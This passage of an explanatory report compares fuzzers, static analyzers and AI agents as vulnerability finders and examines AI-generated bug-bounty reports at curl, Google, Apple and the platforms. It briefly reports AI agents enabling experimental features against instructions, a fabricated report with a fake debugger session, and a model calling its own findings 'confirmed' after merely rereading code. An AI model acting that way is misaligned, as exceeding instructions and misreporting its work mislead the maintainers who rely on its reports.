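The rows are not strictly comparable. FuzzAgent had already applied a filter meant to remove crashes caused by its own harnesses, and the 14 Java crashes came from only three bugs. The language also matters, because a Java library often signals misuse with an error that the harness can recognise and ignore, whereas a C library may corrupt memory. Of the 27 crashes that MASFuzzer's developers attributed to misuse, 17 broke a rule in the library's documentation. For the other 10, it is harder to say whether the caller or the library was at fault.

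Faulty harnesses also hide real flaws. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, audited 586 harnesses in use on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. They found 53 harness defects, and maintainers confirmed 45. Repairing the harnesses exposed two bugs in the libraries being tested, one of which had been in the encryption library OpenSSL for more than 25 years.

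Sheng and colleagues also contacted the maintainers of 50 projects about AI-generated harnesses. More than half never replied and 10% refused. The main concern was the number of false reports they had received from earlier automated tools. The team later sent 42 bug reports from its own system to various projects, and maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. Sheng and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 undecided reports as real. Among the 31 reports with a verdict, 6.5% were false.

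### Static analysis

A static analyzer tries to draw conclusions about every possible run of a program without running it. Mathematicians have proved that no method can do this correctly for all programs, so analyzers have to approximate. Consider a web page that prints one of two reports:

```python
def show_report(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    if name not in ("sales", "stock"):
        name = "sales"
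    run_command("print-report " + name)
```

The name comes from a visitor, and the last line passes it to the operating system as part of a command. If attackers could put any text in the name, they could add their own commands. Many analyzers look for such flaws by marking data from outside as "tainted" and following it through the program. A broad rule would flag every path from a visitor's input to a command, including this one. This flag would be a false alarm, because by the last line the name can only be "sales" or "stock".

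To stop the false alarm, a developer might add an exception that treats a value as safe once the code has compared it with a fixed list. But suppose that another page contains this:

```python
    if name not in ("sales", "stock"):
        log("unexpected report name")
    run_command("print-report " + name)
```

This code records the bad name and then runs the command anyway. The narrower rule misses this flaw, which the broad rule would have caught.

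A better analyzer could tell these two cases apart by working out which values are still possible after the check. But in a real program, the name might pass through a dozen functions and a database first. Wherever the analyzer can't trace the data, it has to treat it as either dangerous, which leads to more false alarms, or safe, which leads to more misses. Tracing data through more of the program finds more flaws but also creates more places where the analyzer has to make this choice.

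Rules can also fail when the code changes in ways that don't affect its behavior. *STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write small Java programs with known bugs, then rewrite them without changing what they did, for instance by renaming a variable or adding a branch that never runs. Both versions contained the same bug, so an analyzer that warned about only one had missed the other. The researchers found 64 faulty rules in five widely used analyzers. When they published, developers had confirmed or fixed only five, and most of the others were awaiting a reply.

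### AI code reading

An AI agent reads code together with its comments, names and documentation, and infers what the programmer intended. In the second web page, the list of names was clearly supposed to limit which reports a visitor could request, but the code doesn't enforce it. An agent can notice this without a rule for that mistake. It can also find logic flaws, where the program runs without faults but does the wrong thing.

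*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system of agents that use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AFuzz starts from a report of an old bug, works out what caused it, looks for the same mistake elsewhere, and tries to write a program that triggers it. Despite its name, it does not generate random inputs. Its main target was V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

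An old V8 compiler bug came from storing a count in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535. The compiler silently cut larger counts down to much smaller numbers. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler, where the code looks quite different. Triggering it takes a program with two tables of 33,000 branches each, written in WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers. A pattern based on the first compiler's code would not match the second compiler's code, and a fuzzer that makes small changes to the old JavaScript test program would be very unlikely to produce such tables.

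AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, in about a month, including three that others had already reported. Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli, a leading JavaScript fuzzer, for 72 hours. It found no bugs and reached 17.85% of the code. The comparison is weak because Fuzzilli ran for much less time and Google had already been fuzzing V8 for years. AFuzz's results do show that those years of fuzzing had missed many bugs. Google paid bounties for only four of the 40, so many of the others may not be security vulnerabilities.

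Inferring intent also leads to false positives, because an agent can misread what the software is meant to guarantee. V8 deliberately crashes when some of its safety checks fail. Such a crash usually means that the protection worked, but an agent may report it as a flaw, so Park and Yun added an automatic warning about these crashes. Their agents were also told not to turn on experimental features that ordinary users don't have, but sometimes did.

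Missing context also causes false positives. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, describe a function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it. Their AI model reported that an attacker could replace the file with a link to another file between the two steps. This is a well-known kind of vulnerability, but the function probably works only on files in a protected system directory, where ordinary users can't create links. The function's own code doesn't show this restriction.

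AI agents miss flaws because they don't consider every possibility and may take a different route each time. Park and Yun selected 21 bugs that versions of AFuzz had found and ran the system five more times on the old report that had led to each one. The most successful version found 15 of the 21 at least once, but only 32 of its 105 attempts succeeded. About 70% of that version's attempts therefore missed a bug that some version of AFuzz had already found from the same report. These misses are also hard to notice because an agent's log shows only which files it opened, not which flaws it failed to consider in them, whereas a fuzzer's coverage record shows which code it never ran.

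### How many false alarms developers tolerate

The best-known accounts of how many false reports developers will tolerate come from static analysis. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes the experience of Coverity, which began selling a static analyzer in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. When more than 30% of the reports were false, people began to ignore the tool and overlooked real bugs among the false ones. Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks.

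Users also tended to dismiss the whole tool if the first three or so reports were false. They often labelled a real bug as false when they did not understand it. One programmer insisted, wrongly, that C allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of several tasks running at once. These errors were not especially hard to find, but they were hard to explain to many users, so the company accepted false negatives to avoid reports that users would treat as false positives.

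Google set a stricter limit and defined false positives differently. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes correct warnings that the developer ignores, but excludes wrong ones that lead to a worthwhile change. Google allowed up to 10% effective false positives among warnings shown during code review, when colleagues check a change before it is added to the codebase, and none for checks that stop a program from being built.

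Google set these limits after several failures. In 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a static analyzer for Java. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. The tool's precision was 44% if every filed report counts as a real finding, but 16% if only fixed ones count. When Google later showed FindBugs warnings in code review, developers lost confidence in the tool because of its effective false positives.

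A clearer warning message can reduce false positives, as Google defines them, without any change to the analysis. One check warned developers when they passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the developers had used formatting codes that the function does not support. The complaints stopped after the team added this explanation to the message.

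Neither limit applies directly to security auditing. Coverity and Google mostly dealt with ordinary bugs, and Google's popular checks were simple and did not follow data across a whole program. Serious vulnerabilities justify lowering the reporting threshold and accepting more false alarms.

### Head-to-head comparisons

*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, June 2026) compared Bandit, a static analyzer for Python, with three open models: Google's gemma3, Meta's llama3.1 and Alibaba's qwen2.5. The models ran on a gaming laptop, and a simple program sent each one a single file at a time, always with the same instructions. The code came from three open-source projects with 101,816 lines in total.

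| Project | Serious Bandit findings | Best recall by any model | False positives, gemma3 | False positives, llama3.1 | False positives, qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaverhabits | 4 | 25% | 88% | 46% | 28% |
| Fail2ban | 37 | 3% | 80% | 40% | 14% |
| Yum | 0 | undefined | 89% | 59% | 40% |

The paper's discussion reports false positive rates of 49% to 90%, but its detailed results range from 14% to 89%. Each rate is the share of findings that the researchers judged clearly wrong, counting only findings that Bandit had not also reported. The wrong findings included ordinary constants that a model flagged as passwords. The models also often gave the wrong location for a problem, sometimes in a file that did not exist.

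The recall figures are less informative than they seem because Yohn and colleagues treated Bandit's medium and high findings as the correct answers. A model got no credit for a real flaw that Bandit had missed, and lost credit for not repeating Bandit's mistakes. The 25% recall for Beaverhabits is equivalent to matching one in four of Bandit's findings. The paper lists recall for Yum as zero, but Bandit had found nothing serious there for the models to match.

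In this test, small models working through isolated files were a poor substitute for Bandit, which also finished each project in under a minute while the models took one to four hours. The result is weak evidence about current agents, because the three models came out between July 2024 and March 2025. They are roughly two years older than the leading models of December 2026 and were far weaker than the best commercial models even in their own time. When Park and Yun tried the newer open models Gemma 4 and GLM-5.1 in AFuzz, Gemma 4 found no bugs starting from 100 old bug reports, and GLM-5.1 found one starting from 27. With Claude Opus 4.6 at its high-effort setting, the same system found nine from 100 reports.

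Nie and colleagues included fuzzers in their comparison, which used five projects from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The projects contained 25 known vulnerabilities among 8,826 functions. The static analyzer CodeQL found two of the 25, and RepoAudit, an analyzer that uses a language model, found one. The fuzzers AFL++, Jazzer and G²Fuzz, which ran for 24 hours on each harness using one processor core, raised no false alarms but found relatively few vulnerabilities. AI agents found the most, whether they used the team's own small model, OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

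The commercial models achieved this while raising a very large number of false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two known flaws, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. Even if each flaw had involved ten functions and the agent had flagged all twenty, its precision would have been about 1%. The agent using o3 wrongly flagged 1,057 functions. The team's own model had the lowest false positive rate of the three and similar overall recall.

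The scoring also favoured agents that flagged many functions. An agent got credit for a vulnerability if it flagged any one of the functions changed by the official fix, so an agent that flagged 55% of functions at random would find a flaw involving three functions about 91% of the time. A fuzzer got credit only if it made the program fail. Nie and colleagues also suspect that the commercial models had been trained on information about one of the projects, the web server Nginx, because they answered correctly about code they had not been shown. Both models date from early 2025, so the results probably understate what current agents can do, but the base-rate problem behind the false alarms applies to any model.

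### What each method finds that the others do not

Coverity's developers called it an open secret that one tool's findings rarely include all of another's, even when the first tool is much better. Static analyzers are good at finding every instance of a known mistake. At Google, for example, engineers run a new check over the company's entire codebase, fix all the existing cases and then block new ones. Fuzzers can find faults that nobody thought to look for, and they provide the input that causes each one. AI agents can find mistakes that depend on what the code is for, as well as known mistakes in an unfamiliar form.

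Few studies directly measure how many bugs AI agents and fuzzers both find. Of the 40 bugs that AFuzz found in V8, only three were duplicates, and V8's own fuzzers had found one of those a day earlier. This suggests AI agents add a lot to fuzzing, but the count understates the overlap, because V8's developers had already fixed most of what years of fuzzing had found. On a program that nobody had fuzzed, the two methods would probably find more of the same bugs.

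The methods can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In tests on 20 libraries, FuzzAgent's AI-written harnesses reached 45% more code branches than the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Developers can use AI to filter a static analyzer's warnings, or have an agent run code to confirm its own findings.

When a team already uses one method, the value of adding another depends on how many vulnerabilities it finds that the first missed. Suppose a fuzzer has found 40 of a program's 100 vulnerabilities, and an AI agent then reports 100 findings, of which 50 are real. If none of those 50 are among the fuzzer's 40, the team knows about 90 vulnerabilities, and half of the agent's reports are both real and new. If the 50 include all of the fuzzer's 40, the agent adds only ten. After removing the duplicates, the team has 60 reports left to check and only one in six is real, although the agent's precision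 is 50% in both cases.

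## What have bug bounties learned from AI-generated reports?

Anyone can send a report to an open bug bounty, so the people who run it see results from every method, from months of careful fuzzing to asking a chatbot a single question. The curl project is the best-documented case because its reports are public and Stenberg has explained each policy change as it happened.

### Curl's bounty before and during the flood

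The curl project started its bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. By the time payments ended on 31 January 2026, outsiders had earned more than $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The average payment was roughly $1,150 per vulnerability.

Most reports were wrong even before AI. About five and a half years into the programme, Stenberg counted 477 reports. The team had confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19%) as bugs with no security consequence. Another 311 (65%) were neither, and one was still undecided. Stenberg nevertheless called the bounty an astounding success. The team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes, so low precision did little harm.

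A few people sent most of the good reports. Twenty-seven researchers shared the project's first 69 rewards, and five of them found 44 of the flaws. One of the five, Harry Sintonen, found 25, more than a third of the 69.

Report quality began to slip in the second half of 2024, and in 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%. AI slop made up about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025. Without it, the confirmed share would still have been only about 6%, far below 15%, so most of the decline came from reports that looked like human work. Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of these reporters too, but the team had no way to tell.

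By then, bad reports also took longer to reject. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four of the seven team members half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The team had received eight reports in the previous week, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

### A report with nothing real in it

In May 2025, a HackerOne user claimed to have found a new kind of attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that carries web pages. Brockmeier (2026) describes the report in *Open source security in spite of AI*, based on a talk by Stenberg. The report included a proof of concept (code meant to demonstrate the attack), instructions for setting up a test machine, and output from GDB, a debugger that lets programmers pause a running program and look inside it. A debugger transcript of a crash normally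 means that someone ran the code and saw it fail.

The function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. In a slide on the anatomy of a slop report, Stenberg lists the same two fabrications, along with a crash that does not happen and made-up values in the processor's registers, its small internal stores.

A search for the function's name would have exposed the report as fake in seconds. Stenberg admits he spent far too long on it because he had seen few such reports at the time. Maintainers are used to reporters who misunderstand real code, so they will probably start by following the argument rather than checking that the code exists. The transcript also looked like proof of hard work, because faking one convincingly took some skill before language models, and few people would have bothered.

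Stenberg learned to recognise slop by its style. The reports were too polite and too long, and were written in perfect English with capitalised titles and many bullet points. When the maintainers asked a question, the reporter often seemed to paste it into a chatbot and send back the reply. These signs no longer work as a filter, because every report curl has received in recent months has involved AI and most describe something real.

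### What the project tried before it stopped paying

The curl project added a question to its submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report as invalid, but users can avoid that the same way. Public ridicule helped a little, but penalties like these work best on people with a reputation to protect, and most of curl's reporters were strangers to the project, often writing under pseudonyms.

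Curl's rewards ran from $500 for a Low flaw to $10,000 for a Critical one, and Stenberg thought the top prize explained why every reporter called their flaw critical. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for tempting people to invent problems in bad faith, which had overloaded the team.

The evidence for this was mixed. In HackerOne's data, reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year, while those to Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. These projects also paid bounties, so money alone can't explain why curl fared worse. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid for reports said the number it received had increased by 600%. On 4 February, a few days after curl's payments ended, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending them might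 not make much difference.

### Fewer false reports, more work

When the project dropped the bounty, it also moved its reports to GitHub, which proved less suitable. It returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards, after which slop was no longer a problem. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, the same share as in the years before the slop. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to a Stenberg post excerpted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the year's reports were bugs but not vulnerabilities. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll they were seeing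 the same trend.

It is unclear whether ending the bounty got rid of the slop, because AI tools improved over the same months. Reporters can now get a working reproducer (an input or script that triggers the fault) with a prompt or two. The number of reports doubled after the bounty ended, so most of these reporters had reasons other than money to submit them.

An accurate report can take far more work than a false one. Maintainers are finished with a false claim once they have disproved it. If the claim is true, they have to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is, often while the reporter argues for a higher rating. They must then fix it, add a test, work out which versions it affects and write the advisory. Stenberg says the assessment takes hours to days per issue, while the fix is usually quick. Duplicates add to the work. When curl announces a fix, other researchers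 also feed it to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby, so one real flaw can lead to several more reports.

This example shows how better reports can increase the workload. The volumes and shares roughly follow Stenberg's figures, except that the share of reports that were just bugs in the first column comes from the years before 2025. The hours are assumptions.

| | 2025 | From March 2026 |
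|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 15 | 30 |
| Vulnerabilities (20 hours each) | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Just bugs (6 hours each) | 3 | 13 |
| Neither (3 hours each) | 11.25 | 12.5 |
| Total hours per month | 67 | about 205 |

The number of reports doubles, but the work triples, even though the number of worthless reports hardly changes. A perfect filter for worthless reports would have saved half of the team's time in 2025, but would save less than a fifth in 2026. The extra hours make curl safer because they go into real problems, but a small team still has to find the time.

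### Which errors curl chose to accept

Each of the project's later policies reduced the maintainers' work but increased the risk that a real flaw would do harm. Under the first, the maintainers took no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) explained that they needed rest after about four months of heavy pressure. Everyone except customers with paid support contracts had to wait for help, even in an emergency, and Stenberg conceded that attackers would probably stay active during the pause. One user objected in a forum thread, *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026), that announcing the pause two weeks ahead invited attackers to start looking for flaws.

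The project normally ships fixes with its regular releases, and it postponed the next one by two weeks, to 2 September. Fixes for most flaws found in July would therefore have reached users only about two weeks late, provided the team cleared its August queue in time. A severe flaw was the greater danger, because the team would normally have rushed out a release to fix it.

In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on neglected work. Stenberg received one report by private email and ignored it. Before the pause, he had learned that the CVE Program requires a response within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case came up. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had. No company bought a support contract to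 get around the pause, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, though many of them may not have heard about it.

He also expected a wave of delayed reports in August, with more duplicates than usual. The relief did not last, and by October he wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that the project had to act to survive.

The second policy is a higher bar for the Low rating. Many recent reports describe combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, or faults so obvious that any developer would notice them. Stenberg argues that treating these as vulnerabilities protects no one and makes work for everybody who has to respond to the advisory. The team considered dismissing all Low findings, but the CVE Program has an appeals process, so another organisation could assign the identifier instead. The team now classes more borderline cases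 as bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

If an application does use one of those odd combinations, its owners will get no advisory. The project still fixes the bug, so people who update are safe, but those who install only security fixes may not be. The higher bar also makes new confirmed rates hard to compare with old ones. Suppose 15 of 100 reports are vulnerabilities and the team reclassifies five of them as ordinary bugs. The confirmed rate falls from 15% to 10%, even though the reports are just as accurate. This is one reason to be careful with the 11% confirmed rate for a batch of findings that Anthropic sent in November.

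Since 26 October 2026, the project has also asked people to report Low and Medium flaws as public issues on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only High and Critical flaws stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below High, so nearly all of the work can now be done in public. Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less effort. He would also like the researchers who examine curl's fixes after each release to do so beforehand.

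Stenberg concedes that the change gives attackers somewhat longer to exploit these flaws, which is worse for curl's users, but says he sees no way to avoid it. Fixes for such flaws were already public before each release, but without mention of security. Attackers can now also read an explanation, often with a working reproducer, before the fix exists. Stenberg thinks someone is unlikely to post a High flaw in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. A greater risk may be that the team itself rates a flaw too low, as others might say it did with the cookie flaw.

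A few weeks of handling reports in public is too short to show whether attackers have benefited. Outside help has not cleared the backlog. In November, 11 of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's batch were still unfixed.

### Google's pause

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, which covers software such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) says the programme is suspended until 2027, but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that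 year. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software.

The evidence does not establish that slop persisted at Google because Google paid for reports and vanished at curl because curl did not. Google gave no figures and did not define "valid". About 85% of curl's reports in 2026 were not vulnerabilities either, so Google's phrase could also describe curl's programme, which Stenberg considers free of slop.

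Google had already tried asking for better evidence. In March, CSO Online (2026) reported that the company would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to the programme. But Google's statement, quoted in the article, only required reporters for certain tiers of project to reproduce the fault in OSS-Fuzz or show that the project had merged their patch. Six months later Google closed the channel anyway. Either the requirement was too weak or too many of the bad reports came from tiers it didn't cover.

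Google now points researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. One advantage of paying for patches is that automated tests can reject many bad ones before anyone reads them. Curl runs about 200 such checks on each proposed change, and Stenberg wrote in January that AI-generated patches had not caused the project the trouble that vulnerability reports had. If a flaw is serious, though, attackers may learn where to look from a public patch before users have the fix.

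### Apple's quota and the $200,000 flaw

Apple limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once. TechSpot reports that a researcher who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days before filing again, but can ask for a higher quota at any time. Apple told the *Financial Times* that the rule was a response to a flood of AI-generated claims. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), amateurs using AI had sent many poor reports, some about flaws that didn't exist.

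The Italian start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks. One, in Screen Sharing, could give an attacker full control of a Mac, and HotHardware cites an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000 for it. When Bynario tried to report this flaw, Apple's system rejected the report because Bynario had used up its submission quota.

Apple's defence against false reports blocked a real one, so the flood of slop that some headlines blamed for hiding the flaw was only an indirect cause. Apple later contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* notes that the official advisory credits Bynario's founder and two other researchers. The miss was temporary, but a researcher with less access to the press might have waited the full 30 days or sold the flaw to someone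 else.

A limit on open reports restricts a skilled researcher with 50 real findings as much as a spammer with 50 invented ones. It does give researchers a reason to send their most serious findings first, but only if they know about the limit beforehand. Even then, they may well find the worst flaw last.

### Figures from the platforms

At HackerOne, submissions in all programmes grew by 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026. HackerOne (2026) says that the share confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. Even with a steady share, customers have more false reports to reject. For every 100 reports they received a year earlier, they would now receive 176, with real findings rising from 25 to 44 and false ones from 75 to 132.

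The share of vulnerabilities rated High or Critical rose to 32%, from a usual 26–28%. By contrast, almost all of curl's are rated Low or Medium. Many HackerOne customers have code that has probably had less scrutiny than curl's, so AI may still be finding serious flaws there that curl's reviewers and fuzzers would have caught years ago.

Customers are also falling behind on fixes. *Security Research Report 2026* (HackerOne, 2026) found that the number of valid reports still open had grown by 131% since 2024, even though the average time to resolve one had fallen from 135 days to 62. HackerOne sells services for validating and fixing findings, so both publications also serve as advertising.

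Queues at Bugcrowd, a rival platform, grew by more than 334% in three weeks in early 2026, not counting legitimate reports from its usual researchers. Many of the new reports came from beginners who hadn't checked what their AI tools produced, and some came from automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk.

Others apparently came from security firms training AI systems. These firms sent thin reports from several fake accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach their models which findings were valid. Ending payments would not stop this abuse, because even a rejection gives the sender training data.

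### What each intake rule removes and what it may deter

| Rule | Noise it removes | Real reports it may deter |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Guesses sent only for the money | Findings by independent researchers who rely on rewards |
| Required reproducer | Invented functions and crashes | Flaws that are hard to trigger on demand |
| Limits based on reputation | Bulk reports from new or careless accounts | Findings by capable newcomers |
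| Refundable deposit | Reports the sender doesn't believe in | Uncertain findings and those of people with little money |
| Pause | None for good | All outside reports while it lasts |

The curl project still received good reports after it ended bounty payments. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported its first high-severity flaw in almost three years, with an excellent reproducer and no prospect of a bounty. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. But Tong works for a company with its own reasons to look for flaws, so the case is weak evidence about independent researchers like those who earned most of curl's rewards. Nobody knows how many flaws go unreported because those researchers have stopped looking.

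When one bug bounty closes, some of the poor reports it attracted may go elsewhere. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* suggests this as one possible reason for a surge of poor reports from huntr, an outside platform that paid for flaws found in some Apache projects. The foundation no longer accepts reports from huntr.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in March 2026 for a different reason. In a statement quoted by Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Ending rewards can reduce that imbalance only by discouraging real reports as well as false ones.

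Requiring a reproducer would have stopped the HTTP/3 report, if someone had run it. Weaker evidence is easier to fake. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software and has also ended its rewards, accepts AI-assisted reports only if the reporter has checked them by hand and can prove it with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The invented debugger session shows that such evidence may prove little. A reproducer also wouldn't filter out many of the 43% of curl's reports that describe ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, since most of those bugs are real.

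Limits based on reputation can spare reliable researchers if the limits depend on the accuracy of reports instead of their volume. Bugcrowd reviews any account that sends ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend it for 30 days if the cause was unchecked AI output. If each report has an independent 5% chance of being valid, a new account has a 60% chance of sending ten invalid reports at the start. That falls to about 20% if each report has a 15% chance of being valid, which is about curl's average, and to about 6% at HackerOne's average of 25%. Because even accounts with average accuracy can trigger the rule by chance, it needs the human review that Bugcrowd attaches to it. It also needs identity checks, because otherwise a suspended user can return under another name, as happened at curl. Bugcrowd promises that researchers who validate their findings will not be affected, but it has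 not published figures to show this.

The effect of a deposit depends on the reward. If a reporter pays a deposit *D*, and a valid finding returns the deposit and earns a reward *R*, then a reporter who cares only about money will submit when the chance of success is greater than *D* / (*R* + *D*). With a $500 reward, a $10 deposit deters only findings with less than a 2% chance. Deterring those below 15% would take a deposit of about $88, which is a lot for a student or for someone in a poor country. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee and a $20 payment for each real flaw. Submitting would then be worthwhile only above a 50% chance, and a successful reporter would gain just $10 after the fee, for what may have been days of work.

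Reports that turn out to be "just bugs", meaning real defects with no security consequence, make deposits even harder to manage. Keeping the deposit would punish people for useful reports and give them a reason to dispute every verdict, while refunding it would leave a large share of the workload in place. Stenberg rejected fees in January because international payments and refunds would create more work and fees would deter some people with legitimate findings, though he did not rule fees out for good.

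Pausing submissions holds back good reports along with bad ones, and most of them arrive later, when some have become duplicates. A pause gives exhausted maintainers a rest, but it won't fix the overload of a team that needs one every few months.

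## Why do tool makers and maintainers report different error rates?

In early November 2026, Anthropic reported that 94% of its models' reviewed findings were real. Later that month, curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of a batch of findings from Anthropic as vulnerabilities. The two figures are compatible because the reviewers, the findings and the standards used to judge them were all different.

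### What the 94% measures

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers get models as capable as Mythos Preview. As part of this work it scans open-source projects itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
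| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Dividing 6,009 by 6,376 gives 94.2%, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate. Statisticians usually use that term for recall, but this figure is a kind of precision and does not measure what the models missed.

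Anthropic has engaged six firms to review its findings. They reproduce each issue, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if a firm "confirmed [it] as real, including duplicates and 'won't fix' findings". A duplicate is a real bug that somebody had already reported. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer will probably not fix, for instance because normal use never reaches the faulty code.

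Anthropic uses this definition because it gets the firms' verdicts first and learns what maintainers think only after they have received and assessed a report. It concedes that a firm may sometimes be wrong, and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure.

The definition is useful for measuring how often a model invents bugs. But the 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that nobody will fix, which maintainers don't consider worth reporting.

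The rate also doesn't cover most of the reports maintainers received. Of the 5,087 reports sent, 63% went out without the firms checking them, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. More than 4,000 findings that the firms had judged valid had not been sent, many because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

### The five-sixths that nobody has reviewed

The firms have reviewed about one candidate in six. The share of all candidates that are valid could be anywhere from 16%, if the other 31,590 are all false, to 99%, if they are all real. The dashboard's totals alone can't narrow that range, so applying 94.2% to all the candidates assumes that the reviewed ones are typical.

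The findings that the firms review probably aren't representative of the rest, because Anthropic sends them the ones that look most severe first. It is hard to say which way this biases the error rate. Findings reported as severe often involve memory corruption, which a test run can confirm, and that would make them more reliable than the rest. But reporting a severe flaw also involves making more claims than reporting a minor one, and any of them could be wrong.

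A little evidence suggests that the rate holds up beyond the first findings reviewed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, reports that reviewers had judged 1,587 (90.6%) of 1,752 findings valid, all 1,752 of which Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. If the November totals include nearly all of these findings, the firms judged about 96% of the other 4,600 or so valid. However, those later findings may also have been mostly severe.

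### How curl judged Anthropic's findings

Curl's maintainers have publicly assessed two sets of findings from Anthropic's models. In May 2026 they received the results of a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code, run for them by someone with access to the model. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, was amused that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, since the AI had confirmed them itself by rereading the source code.

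After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as just a bug. They judged the other three false positives because curl's documentation already describes the behaviour. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was evidently better at finding defects than at identifying which ones affected security.

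Curl was also a hard target. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so few easy flaws were left. The base rate of flaws was therefore probably low, which reduces any tool's precision.

The second set came from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic opened to outside projects in October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company's models had produced over 29,000 candidates by then, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), projects that enrol can skip the wait for human review by receiving unreviewed reports, and the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

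A curl maintainer enrolled the project at the end of October, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one of them Medium and the other 44 Low. Stenberg filed them as public issues over several days to soften the impact on the team, which reached these verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all rated Low;
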